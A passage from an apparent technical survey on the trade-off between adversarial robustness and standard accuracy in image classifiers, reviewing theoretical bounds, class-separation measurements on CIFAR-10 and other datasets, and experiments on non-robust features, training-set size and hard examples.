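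All these versions concern the fit to training data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust accuracy on new data as an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step toward solving it. Let R be a function's average squared error on the training data, L its Lipschitz constant and ρ an ℓ2 budget. An attack can change the function's output by at most Lρ, so its robust error on the training data is at most (√R + Lρ)². No function can have an expected error below σ² on new data, with or without an attack. Hence

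robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With a noise variance of 0.04, a training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the robust error is at most 0.0225 on the training data but at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth function that fits noise can therefore look more robust on its training set than it is on new data.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on L. They recovered the n^(1/d) of Wu and colleagues when they considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. The bound also depended on the attack budget when they considered only functions with a small robust error. Neither version depends directly on the number of weights, so neither shows that larger networks generalize more robustly. The results also apply only to squared error, and the paper includes no experiments.

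### What should happen as data and networks grow

The theorems make different predictions about larger datasets and larger networks:

| Obstacle | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates (Gaussian classes) | Robust accuracy rises once n reaches the order of ε²√d | None, since a linear classifier is enough |
| Labels without a pattern (hypercube) | Almost none until the dataset is exponentially large | None without the data |
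| Too few examples to correct the learner's preferences | The loss of standard accuracy shrinks, even if the new data are unlabeled | Not covered by the theorem |
| Computing time | None if the search stays exponentially long | None by itself |
| Classifiers that are too simple | None | Both accuracies can rise once the network can represent the robust classifier |
| Law of robustness | Smoothly fitting noisy labels takes a larger network | The minimum Lipschitz constant falls as 1/√p |

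Of these obstacles, only the hypercube with a budget of at least 2δ and the learner's misplaced preferences directly predict a loss of standard accuracy that more data would reduce. A few million extra images might remove most of the loss if misplaced preferences are the main cause, but if images resemble the hypercube, the loss would persist with any dataset anyone could collect. The trade-off theorems, by contrast, predict a loss that remains even with infinite data.

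Training sets and networks may also have to grow together. A network that is too simple will stop improving as data are added, and a larger one will gain little if its training set does not contain enough data to determine the robust classifier. An experiment that enlarges only one and finds no improvement therefore does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict.

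## Evidence that real images allow a classifier both accurate and robust

The trade-off theorems rule out a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as possible, while the learning theorems assume that one exists. Which theorems apply to photographs depends partly on how close pictures of different classes are to each other. An attacker with budget ε can turn two pictures into the same picture only if they are at most 2ε apart. If no cat picture is that close to a dog picture, an attacked picture could have come from only one of the two classes. In the standard datasets, the closest pictures of different classes are more than 2ε apart. But these distances were measured on samples of tens of thousands of pictures, and they are much weaker evidence about pictures outside the sample.

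### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched each of four datasets for the two images with different labels that were closest in ℓ∞ distance. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training picture | Half the training-set distance |
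|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

An attacker whose budget is below the limit in the last column cannot make any two differently labeled training pictures identical. In CIFAR-10, even the closest such pair differs by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one pixel value, which puts the limit at about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Differently labeled MNIST pictures remain separated at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. SVHN has the lowest limit, only one and a half times its usual budget.

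Yang and colleagues computed the figures in the table after removing a few pictures. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 entries: two copies of one picture, labeled 1 and 5, and one very noisy picture. They also removed two noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet, along with three pictures that each appear twice, once labeled cat and once labeled dog. No classifier can get both copies right when their labels differ, but there are too few such pictures to affect accuracy noticeably.

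### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues proved that separation between classes is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class with the member nearest to its input. If an attacker moves an input x of class y to a point x′ less than r away, then x′ is still more than r from every member of the other classes, so the classifier still answers y.

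1. Since x belongs to class y, the distance from x′ to class y is less than r.
2. Every member of another class is at least 2r from x. By the triangle inequality, it is more than r from x′.
3. Class y is therefore still the closest, and the answer is correct.

The classifier's scores also change smoothly, because Yang and colleagues divide each distance by r, which gives every score a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. On an unaltered input, the score of the correct class differs from every other score by at least 2, so the Lipschitz certificate described earlier gives a safe radius of r. Robustness therefore requires only that the function change slowly near the data, not that it be flat everywhere.

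Building this classifier would require every possible member of each class, so the proof establishes only that it exists. Yang and colleagues also tested whether a neural network of ordinary design could represent something similar, by letting the training procedure use the test pictures. The resulting network for CIFAR-10 classified 100% of the test pictures correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Accuracy under attack was 99.90% for SVHN and 99.98% for MNIST. The networks were therefore large enough to label these pictures robustly. A network that had memorized the pictures would score equally well, so the experiment does not show how robust such a network can be on new ones.

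### Pairing pictures that an attacker can merge

The smallest distance between two classes can depend on a single unusual pair of images. Bhagoji and colleagues instead calculated how much error the close pairs make unavoidable for a given budget. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

1. Draw a line between every cat and every horse that are at most 2ε apart.
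2. Find the largest possible set of lines in which no picture appears twice. Let m be the number of lines in it.
3. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one picture on each of these lines wrong, so at least m of the 4,000 pictures are wrong.
4. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, some set of m pictures touches every line. If the classifier gives up on those, no two of the remaining pictures conflict, and it can get all of them right.

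The lowest possible robust error on the sample is therefore exactly m/4,000. If 200 separate pairs could be merged, for example, it would be 5%. The general form of the argument, for distributions instead of samples, uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving an input onto one from the other class costs nothing if the two are within 2ε, and 1 otherwise. With D for the lowest total cost and equally common classes,

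lowest robust error = (1 − D)/2

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, found a shorter proof of this formula and applied it to classes 3 and 5, with 5,000 pictures of each. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and dogs, and the lowest possible robust error was zero at every ℓ∞ budget up to 40/255, five times the usual budget. Bhagoji and colleagues had likewise found that their ℓ∞ bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform gray.

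Their ℓ2 results are more informative because they include a comparison of the bound with trained networks. Adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than the bound on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet for cats and dogs, Pydi and Jog's bound was still zero at a budget of 3.

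Bhagoji and colleagues tested the networks on the same images they used to compute the bound, so the gap between the networks' results and the bound cannot come from a failure to generalize to new images. On CIFAR-10, there are perturbation budgets at which a classifier that labels these images robustly exists but training fails to find one. The cause must be the network's design or the training procedure.

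### More than two classes

With three classes, an attacker may be able to move three pictures to a single point instead of two, and a classifier can get only one of the three right. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, compute the resulting limit on robust accuracy with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The program lists every group of pictures, all from different classes, that an attacker can move to a single point, including each picture on its own. It then divides each picture's share of the data among the groups that contain it so that the total weight of the groups is as small as possible. That total is the highest possible robust accuracy.

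Consider three pictures, one from each of three classes, that are all 1 apart in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker with a budget below 0.5 cannot make any two of them identical, so a perfect robust classifier exists. With a budget from 0.5 to about 0.577, the attacker can make any two identical, but not all three. The program gives each pair a weight of 1/6, so the limit is 50%. A classifier reaches this limit by choosing at random between the two possible labels at each point where two pictures can be made identical. Without randomness, it could get only one of the three pictures right. Above 0.577, the attacker can move all three to the center of the triangle, and the limit falls to 33%.

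The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of classes, so García Trillos and colleagues consider only groups of up to two or three pictures. This can underestimate the attacker's strength but never overestimate it, so the result is still a valid lower bound on robust error. They tested the method on 100 pictures from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Allowing groups of three instead of two made almost no difference when the robust error was below 30%.

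Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 training images and found that no two with different labels are within 2ε of each other at the usual ℓ∞ budget ε. Changes within that budget therefore cannot turn two images with different labels into the same image, so the lowest possible robust error on the training set, across all ten classes, is zero.

### From a sample to all pictures

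Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. They acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images but that they measured only those in the datasets. They argue that any close pairs of images from different classes must be rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should be possible.

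Yang and colleagues also reply to Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem assumes data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The classes in that data are not separated, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian noise can take any value. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, where η is the average size of a weak feature. Yang and colleagues compare this with the distances between real images and conclude that the usual budgets are far too small for the theorem to apply.

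The comparison fails because a sample from the Tsipras distribution would also look well separated. The earlier example had 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 and a budget of 0.06. If 25,000 inputs are drawn from each class, there are 625 million pairs from opposite classes. The difference between two inputs in any one weak feature is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that all 10,000 differences are smaller than 4 is about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The chance that this happens for any of the 625 million pairs is less than one in 100 billion.

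The closest pair in this sample is thus almost certainly more than 60 times the budget apart, compared with about 7 times for CIFAR-10. The pairing method would give a lowest robust error of zero, but the true figure for the full distribution is 5%. In thousands of dimensions, two random inputs almost always differ substantially in at least one coordinate, so a sample of this size is separated whether or not the distribution is. The distance between the closest inputs also gives no information about η, which depends on the difference between class averages.

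Yang and colleagues found that pictures with different labels were better separated under the real labels than under random ones. This means that the closest pictures tend to share a label, as near-duplicates would, but it does not establish that pictures from different classes are never close.

A rough calculation suggests that, even if the classes overlap, a dataset would need over a trillion pictures for the distance between the closest two from different classes to fall from 0.212 to twice the usual budget. This assumes that pictures vary in about 28 independent ways, as Prach and Lampert estimated for CIFAR-10. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, n, so the distance between the closest two shrinks as n^(−2/28). People give a photograph the same label after any change within the budget. This is better evidence that the classes are separated, because people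 could not do so if such changes could turn a cat and a dog into the same picture.

**Blurred pictures.** Pydi and Jog tried to get from the sample to something closer to the true distribution by replacing each picture with a cloud of Gaussian noise centered on it. For cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound on robust error rose from zero to 25%. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the clouds are enormous. For two clouds with standard deviation σ whose centers are a distance s apart, the lowest robust error is

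Φ(−(s/2 − ε)/σ)

Pydi and Jog set σ to half the average distance between pictures from the two classes. For two pictures at that average distance, s/2 equals σ, so the error is Φ(−1), or 16%, even without an attack. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, two CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 20 apart in the ℓ2 norm. That makes σ about 10, so the noise in each pixel value is about ten times the range from black to white.

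A more moderate blur would leave the error near zero. A zero bound at a budget of 3 means that every cat in the sample is more than 6 away from every dog. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel value, as much as the pictures themselves vary, and the classifier answers with the class of the nearest original picture. An attacker with the usual budget of 0.5 then succeeds on a cat only if the noise has moved it at least 2.5, or ten standard deviations, toward one of the dogs. This practically never happens, even with 5,000 dogs in the sample. Neither version of the blur is a good model of new pictures, because a new photograph of a cat is not an old photograph plus random noise.

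Even if the classes of photographs are fully separated, it may be impossible to learn the robust classifier from the available data. In Prach and Lampert's hypercube example, inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so Yang and colleagues' classifier exists, but no algorithm can learn it without exponentially many examples. The theorem about separated classes is therefore compatible with every learning obstacle in the previous section. It rules out only class overlap as an explanation, and only if the classes are also separated beyond the sample.

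### How far a robust decision boundary moves

If the classes do overlap, the cost of robustness depends on how different the best robust classifier is from the Bayes classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved in October 2026 that the two are close when the budget is small. They consider two classes and allow any classifier at all, so the limits of a particular network play no part. Let A₀ be the region where the Bayes classifier answers "class 1", and let A be the corresponding region for a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. Within any bounded part of the input space,

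distance between A and A₀ ≤ C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

distance between A and A₀ ≤ C₀√ε if it may have corners

The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. C₀ and C₁ depend on the data distribution, the norm and the number of dimensions, but not on the budget.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the class's frequency. Suppose the classifier answers "class 1" to the left of a boundary b and "class 0" to the right.

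1. Under attack, the errors are the class 0 inputs to the left of b + ε and the class 1 inputs to the right of b − ε. At the best b, moving the boundary slightly gains nothing, so ρ₀(b + ε) = ρ₁(b − ε).
2. If neither density changes at a rate faster than M, then ρ₀(b) and ρ₁(b) differ by at most 2Mε.
3. At the Bayes boundary b₀, the densities are equal. The theorem assumes that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from b₀, at some rate c. The robust boundary is therefore at most 2Mε/c away from b₀.

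In higher dimensions, the boundary can also curve, which changes the balance in step 1. For a smooth Bayes boundary, this effect is also of order ε. At a distance t from a corner, the effect can be of order ε/t, while the difference between the densities is of order t. The two are equal when t is about √ε, which explains the weaker bound.

Morris and colleagues describe their result as a limit on how much accuracy robust classifiers lose, but they define accuracy as the distance between the regions, not as the share of correct answers. The loss of standard accuracy is the difference between the two densities, summed over all points where the classifiers disagree. This difference is small near the Bayes boundary, so a small shift in the decision boundary may barely reduce standard accuracy.

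The earlier rare-class example from Dobriban and colleagues shows how the boundary's movement relates to the loss of standard accuracy. With the rare class centered at 1 and the common one at −1, the Bayes boundary is at 0.69, and the best robust boundary is at 0.69/(1 − ε). A perturbation budget ε of 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.08 and lowers standard accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. A budget of 0.5 moves the boundary by 0.69, about 9 times as far, and lowers standard accuracy by 2.5 points, more than 50 times as much.

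With thousands of dimensions, a small distance no longer guarantees a small loss, because a thin layer around the boundary can contain most of the data. The constants also grow with the number of dimensions, and C₁ is proportional to it when the Bayes boundary is smooth. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, and the usual budget of ε = 8/255, ε times the number of dimensions is about 96. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is uninformative unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01. The bound still improves on an earlier result by Morris and Murray, in which the distance was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), or 0.999 for the same ε and d.

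The theorem also assumes that both classes have positive density at the Bayes boundary. If the classes of photographs are separated, no photographs lie at that boundary, and many other boundaries have the same, lowest possible standard error. The theorem then does not apply, and it is not needed, because the classifier of Yang and colleagues is perfectly accurate and robust.

For a classifier computed from a finite sample, Morris and colleagues proved the same bounds if the sample is large enough. Up to logarithms and constants, the number of examples must be at least

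ε^(−1.5d) if the boundary may have corners

ε^(−2d) if it is smooth

The smooth case requires more examples because it guarantees a smaller distance. It needs data in practically every ball of radius ε² in the input space. Morris and colleagues expect that balls of radius ε, or about ε^(−d) examples, would be enough, and they attribute the difference to their method of proof. With a budget ε of 8/255 and a dimension d of 28 instead of 3,072, the smaller number is still about 10⁴², and the proven number for a boundary with corners is about 10⁶³.

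## Experiments on what adversarially trained models lose

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, even though a classifier of photographs that is both accurate and robust may well exist. The distances between images do not explain this loss. One possible explanation is that some patterns that help a network label ordinary images are too fragile to survive an attack, and no robust patterns can replace them. Another is that robust replacements exist, but networks need more images to learn them. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by altering the training images and by varying their number.

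### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that fragile patterns are real properties of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1,

usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ]

usefulness under attack = E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

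A useful non-robust feature has positive usefulness that turns negative under attack. In the earlier example from Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03, which an attack with a budget of 0.06 changes to −0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by building a training set in which only adversarial changes connect the pictures to the right classes.

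1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. In the random-label set, the choice is random. In the shifted-label set, it is always the next class in the list, so every deer gets the target "dog".
3. Change the picture slightly, so that the network assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.
4. Save the changed picture with the target class as its label. To a person, it is still a deer, and the label "dog" looks like a mistake.
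5. Train a new network on the saved pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training set | Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, while guessing would give 10%. A network could fit the shifted-label set perfectly by applying the shifted labels, such as dog for every deer, but it would then get every test picture wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something from the small changes that also holds for ordinary photographs, not only quirks of the first network.

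The 63.3% from the random-label set is weaker evidence for non-robust features than the 43.7% from the shifted-label set. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that an attack can also move robust features a little. For example, if a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker might be able to change it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature's original value useless, but the attack moves it by 0.1 toward the assigned label on every picture, and a network can learn from this small shift. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, so robust features could account for a sizable part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted-label set, it reached only 6.8%, below chance, because the robust features in that set point to the wrong class.

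A network can also learn from wrong labels on pictures that have no adversarial changes. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabeled pictures reached 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but argued that this information consists of useful features. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the new one can learn that frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds. Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is not enough to prove that the learned features are fragile. In the shifted-label set, the conclusion that they are fragile depends on the adversarial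 changes being small.

### Adversarial changes that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found attacks that contain no useful features. The attack looks for a changed picture x′ that makes

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, correct class)

as small as possible, where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten others trained on the same task. The change has to fool f while the other networks go on giving the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled f on 98.6% of pictures, but it produced the target class in a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary attacks did so on 52.1%.

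Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A new network trained on ordinary attacks classified 23.7% of test images correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, so at this perturbation budget it followed the visible object more often than the small changes. A network trained on the non-transferable attacks classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned almost nothing from the changes.

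A second example shows that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier tells them apart under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels required a function that changes steeply, as in the law of robustness.

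Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had not meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so repairing a network's flaws will not be enough to make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's attacks strengthen the link between features and transfer, since the attacks from which a new network learned nothing also did not transfer to other networks.

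Ordinary attacks exploit features more often when the budget is larger. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful attack changed the average output of four other networks of the same design. If this output moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the attack had probably exploited a flaw in one network. By this criterion, 64% of successful attacks exploited such flaws at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, the usual budget. At that budget, attacks on normally trained networks therefore work almost entirely by changing features that several networks share.

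Adversarial training makes these shared features harder to change. The average ℓ∞ change needed to alter them rose from about 3/255 for a normally trained network to 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues compared this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights whose small changes do not raise the loss much. Sharpness-aware minimization reduced the share of flaw-based attacks at 1/255 from 64% to 28% but left the change needed to alter shared features at about 3/255. Earlier work had found that it gives some robustness to very small attacks without lowering standard accuracy. Repairing flaws may therefore not reduce accuracy, in which case adversarial training lowers accuracy because the model stops using some features.

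### A training set with fewer fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. They treated the activations of an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer, as robust features. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until its activations nearly matched those of the training picture, then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Features that the robust network ignores should still come from the unrelated picture, so they should not help to predict the label. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a control set in the same way from a normally trained network.

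| Training method and set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the robust set gave a network some robustness without using adversarial examples, so the vulnerability of normal networks depends on the data as well as the training method. Standard accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points after training on the robust set and by 7.6 after training on the control set, so most of the loss probably comes from rebuilding the pictures rather than from robustness.

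The robust set also retains many fragile features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained on their robust set had a robust accuracy of 42% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, but 2% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 62% at 8/255 under the same attack. The attack targeted one particular wrong class per picture, which makes it easier to resist than an attack that can target any wrong class. About 90% of the successful attacks on the robust-set network at 8/255 changed features that other networks trained on the set shared. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset cannot ensure that a network uses robust features, because ordinary training can assemble fragile features from the same pictures.

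These experiments confirm one condition of Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off theorem, that data contain useful features an attacker can reverse. The theorem also requires that robust features alone are not enough for high accuracy, and none of the experiments tests this. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution with non-robust features on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but standard training does not.

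Useful non-robust features also fit the explanation based on a shortage of data. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network that ignores these features gets less information from each picture and should need more pictures to learn the same task. Needing more data could be enough by itself to lower the network's standard accuracy.

### Directions in which pictures barely vary

In these experiments, any function of the picture counts as a feature. Prach and Lampert looked more concretely for directions in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures that predict the label even though the pictures hardly differ along them. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these. Prach and Lampert removed some of the components from every picture, then trained an ordinary network and a separate certified network on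 what remained.

Each layer of the certified network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. An image counts as certified if the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε. The factor is √2 instead of the earlier certificate's 2 because the bound applies to all the scores together. The ℓ2 budget ε is 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

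| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network: standard accuracy | Certified network: certified robust accuracy, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% / 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% / 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% / 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% / 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% / 62% |

The principal components after the first 512 hold 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of test pictures correctly. The certified network can hardly use them, even on its training pictures. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance and still give 39% standard accuracy. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two pictures typically differ by about 0.28 in these last components, so an attacker who can move each picture by 0.14 can make a typical pair identical there.

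Prach and Lampert compare components 1–16 and 513–3,072 combined with the hypercube in their theorem, where the large features are hard to learn from and a tiny one reveals the label. Adding the low-variance components to the first 16 raised standard accuracy from 43% to 86%, but certified robust accuracy only from 31% to 35%. Using the first 16 components, the certified network can fit many training pictures robustly, but it generalizes poorly.

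This resemblance depends on removing components 17–512, which contain much of the robust information in CIFAR-10. Restoring them raises certified robust accuracy from 35% to 62%. The table also shows that a network would lose little standard accuracy by ignoring the low-variance directions. Without components 513–3,072, an ordinary network still reaches 91%, 3 points less than with all of them, because most of the information they contain about the label is also in the first 512. A certified network loses much more than 3 points, so much of its loss must have another source, such as fragile patterns within the first 512 components or too few images to learn the robust patterns.

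### The number of training pictures

Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to test the effect of training set size. They kept computing time constant by making proportionally more passes through smaller subsets. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit leveled off.

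Certified robust accuracy was 62% with 50,000 pictures. If this trend continued, it would reach 94%, the ordinary network's standard accuracy, at about 4 million pictures. The gains must eventually slow, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve flattened as it approached that limit. Certified networks of a fixed size kept improving with up to a million synthetic pictures, but by less and less.

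The rising curve is strong evidence that a shortage of data limits robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence against a conflict between robustness and accuracy, because robust accuracy could still have a ceiling above the levels the experiment reached. The curve also does not measure the difference in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the standard accuracy of networks trained with and without ℓ2 attacks, using training sets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. When the training set was small, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. They attribute this to the attacked images, which act as extra training examples and keep the network from relying on accidental patterns. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.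 Training with ℓ∞ attacks gave similar results.

The finding that adversarial training lowers accuracy only when data are plentiful fits a conflict between robustness and accuracy, because ordinary training needs enough images to learn the weak but real features that adversarial training gives up. But Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Both findings can be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks, with the turning point depending on the dataset, the attack and the network. The original training sets are too small to show whether the loss would eventually disappear, but the success of robust self-training with extra unlabeled images suggests that at least part of it would.

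### Fitting the training pictures but not the test pictures

Prach and Lampert trained two certified networks for 3,000 passes without the usual random crops and flips, and both fitted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. One had nearly perfect certified accuracy on those images even for ℓ2 changes of length 1, seven times the budget. Both did much worse on test images, but their fit to the training images shows that they were not too small for a training set of this size. A larger set might require a larger network.

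The special layers of certified networks are not the main obstacle either. Prach and Lampert trained one network design with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. When t is zero, the size of the scores does not matter, so the network can base its answer on tiny differences between them. A larger t rewards large differences, which attacks cannot easily reverse.

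| t | Standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The same network design can be accurate or fairly robust, but no value of t made it both. The network may have to give up features that nothing can replace, or it may have too few training images to learn replacements, and this result fits either explanation.

Yang and colleagues found similar gaps between training and test accuracy in networks without certificates. Of the training methods they compared on real images, the three that gave the most robust networks were adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training. All three left large gaps, both with and without attacks. They then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. On two datasets with large gaps, dropout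 narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and raised both standard and robust test accuracy. A network at the limit of a trade-off could not improve on both measures at once, so the networks trained without dropout were below any such limit, though the experiment does not show how far below.

In adversarial training, fitting the training set more closely can lower robust accuracy on test pictures. Rice and colleagues studied this effect, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. It typically begins when the training procedure reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Robust accuracy then keeps rising on the training pictures but soon falls on the test pictures. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the corresponding drop in standard accuracy is slight.

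### Hard training pictures

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced much of robust overfitting to a minority of the training pictures. They ranked CIFAR-10 pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust accuracy on test pictures began to fall just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training pictures, while its accuracy on the easiest 10,000 hardly changed. An adversarially trained network could reach almost 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest pictures if they were in its training set, but about 0% if they were not, so networks trained on these pictures had memorized them individually.

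Lee and colleagues then left some of the pictures out of adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Leaving out the hardest pictures raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5. Lee and colleagues infer that networks learn mainly non-robust features from these pictures. Results from training on only the hardest 10,000 pictures support this. Ordinary training on them gave 77.6% standard accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000, so the hard pictures contain plenty of useful information. Adversarial training on them gave only 19.9% standard and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easy ones.

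This difference could have causes other than a conflict in the data, although it looks like the clearest sign of one because the two sets are the same size and ordinary networks learn about equally well from both. The hard pictures may be unusual views or rare varieties of an object, with few similar pictures in the training set. People can label most such pictures despite small changes, so the pictures must contain robust features, which a network might learn from a larger collection. The ranking also selects pictures that a network was slow to learn, which could explain part of the difference.

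Lee and colleagues avoided most of the loss of standard accuracy by keeping every picture but training the network to be less certain about the harder ones. They did this by moving part of the weight on the correct label to the other classes. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 87%. The trade-off between standard and robust accuracy in the table is therefore not inevitable with these data, because the network can learn from the hard pictures without memorizing them. Applied to TRADES, the method raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, or by 0.6 points when robust self-training supplied additional unlabeled pictures. Memorization should do less harm with more data, but a difference of half a point is too small to establish this.

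## Defenses that were broken and defenses that carry proofs

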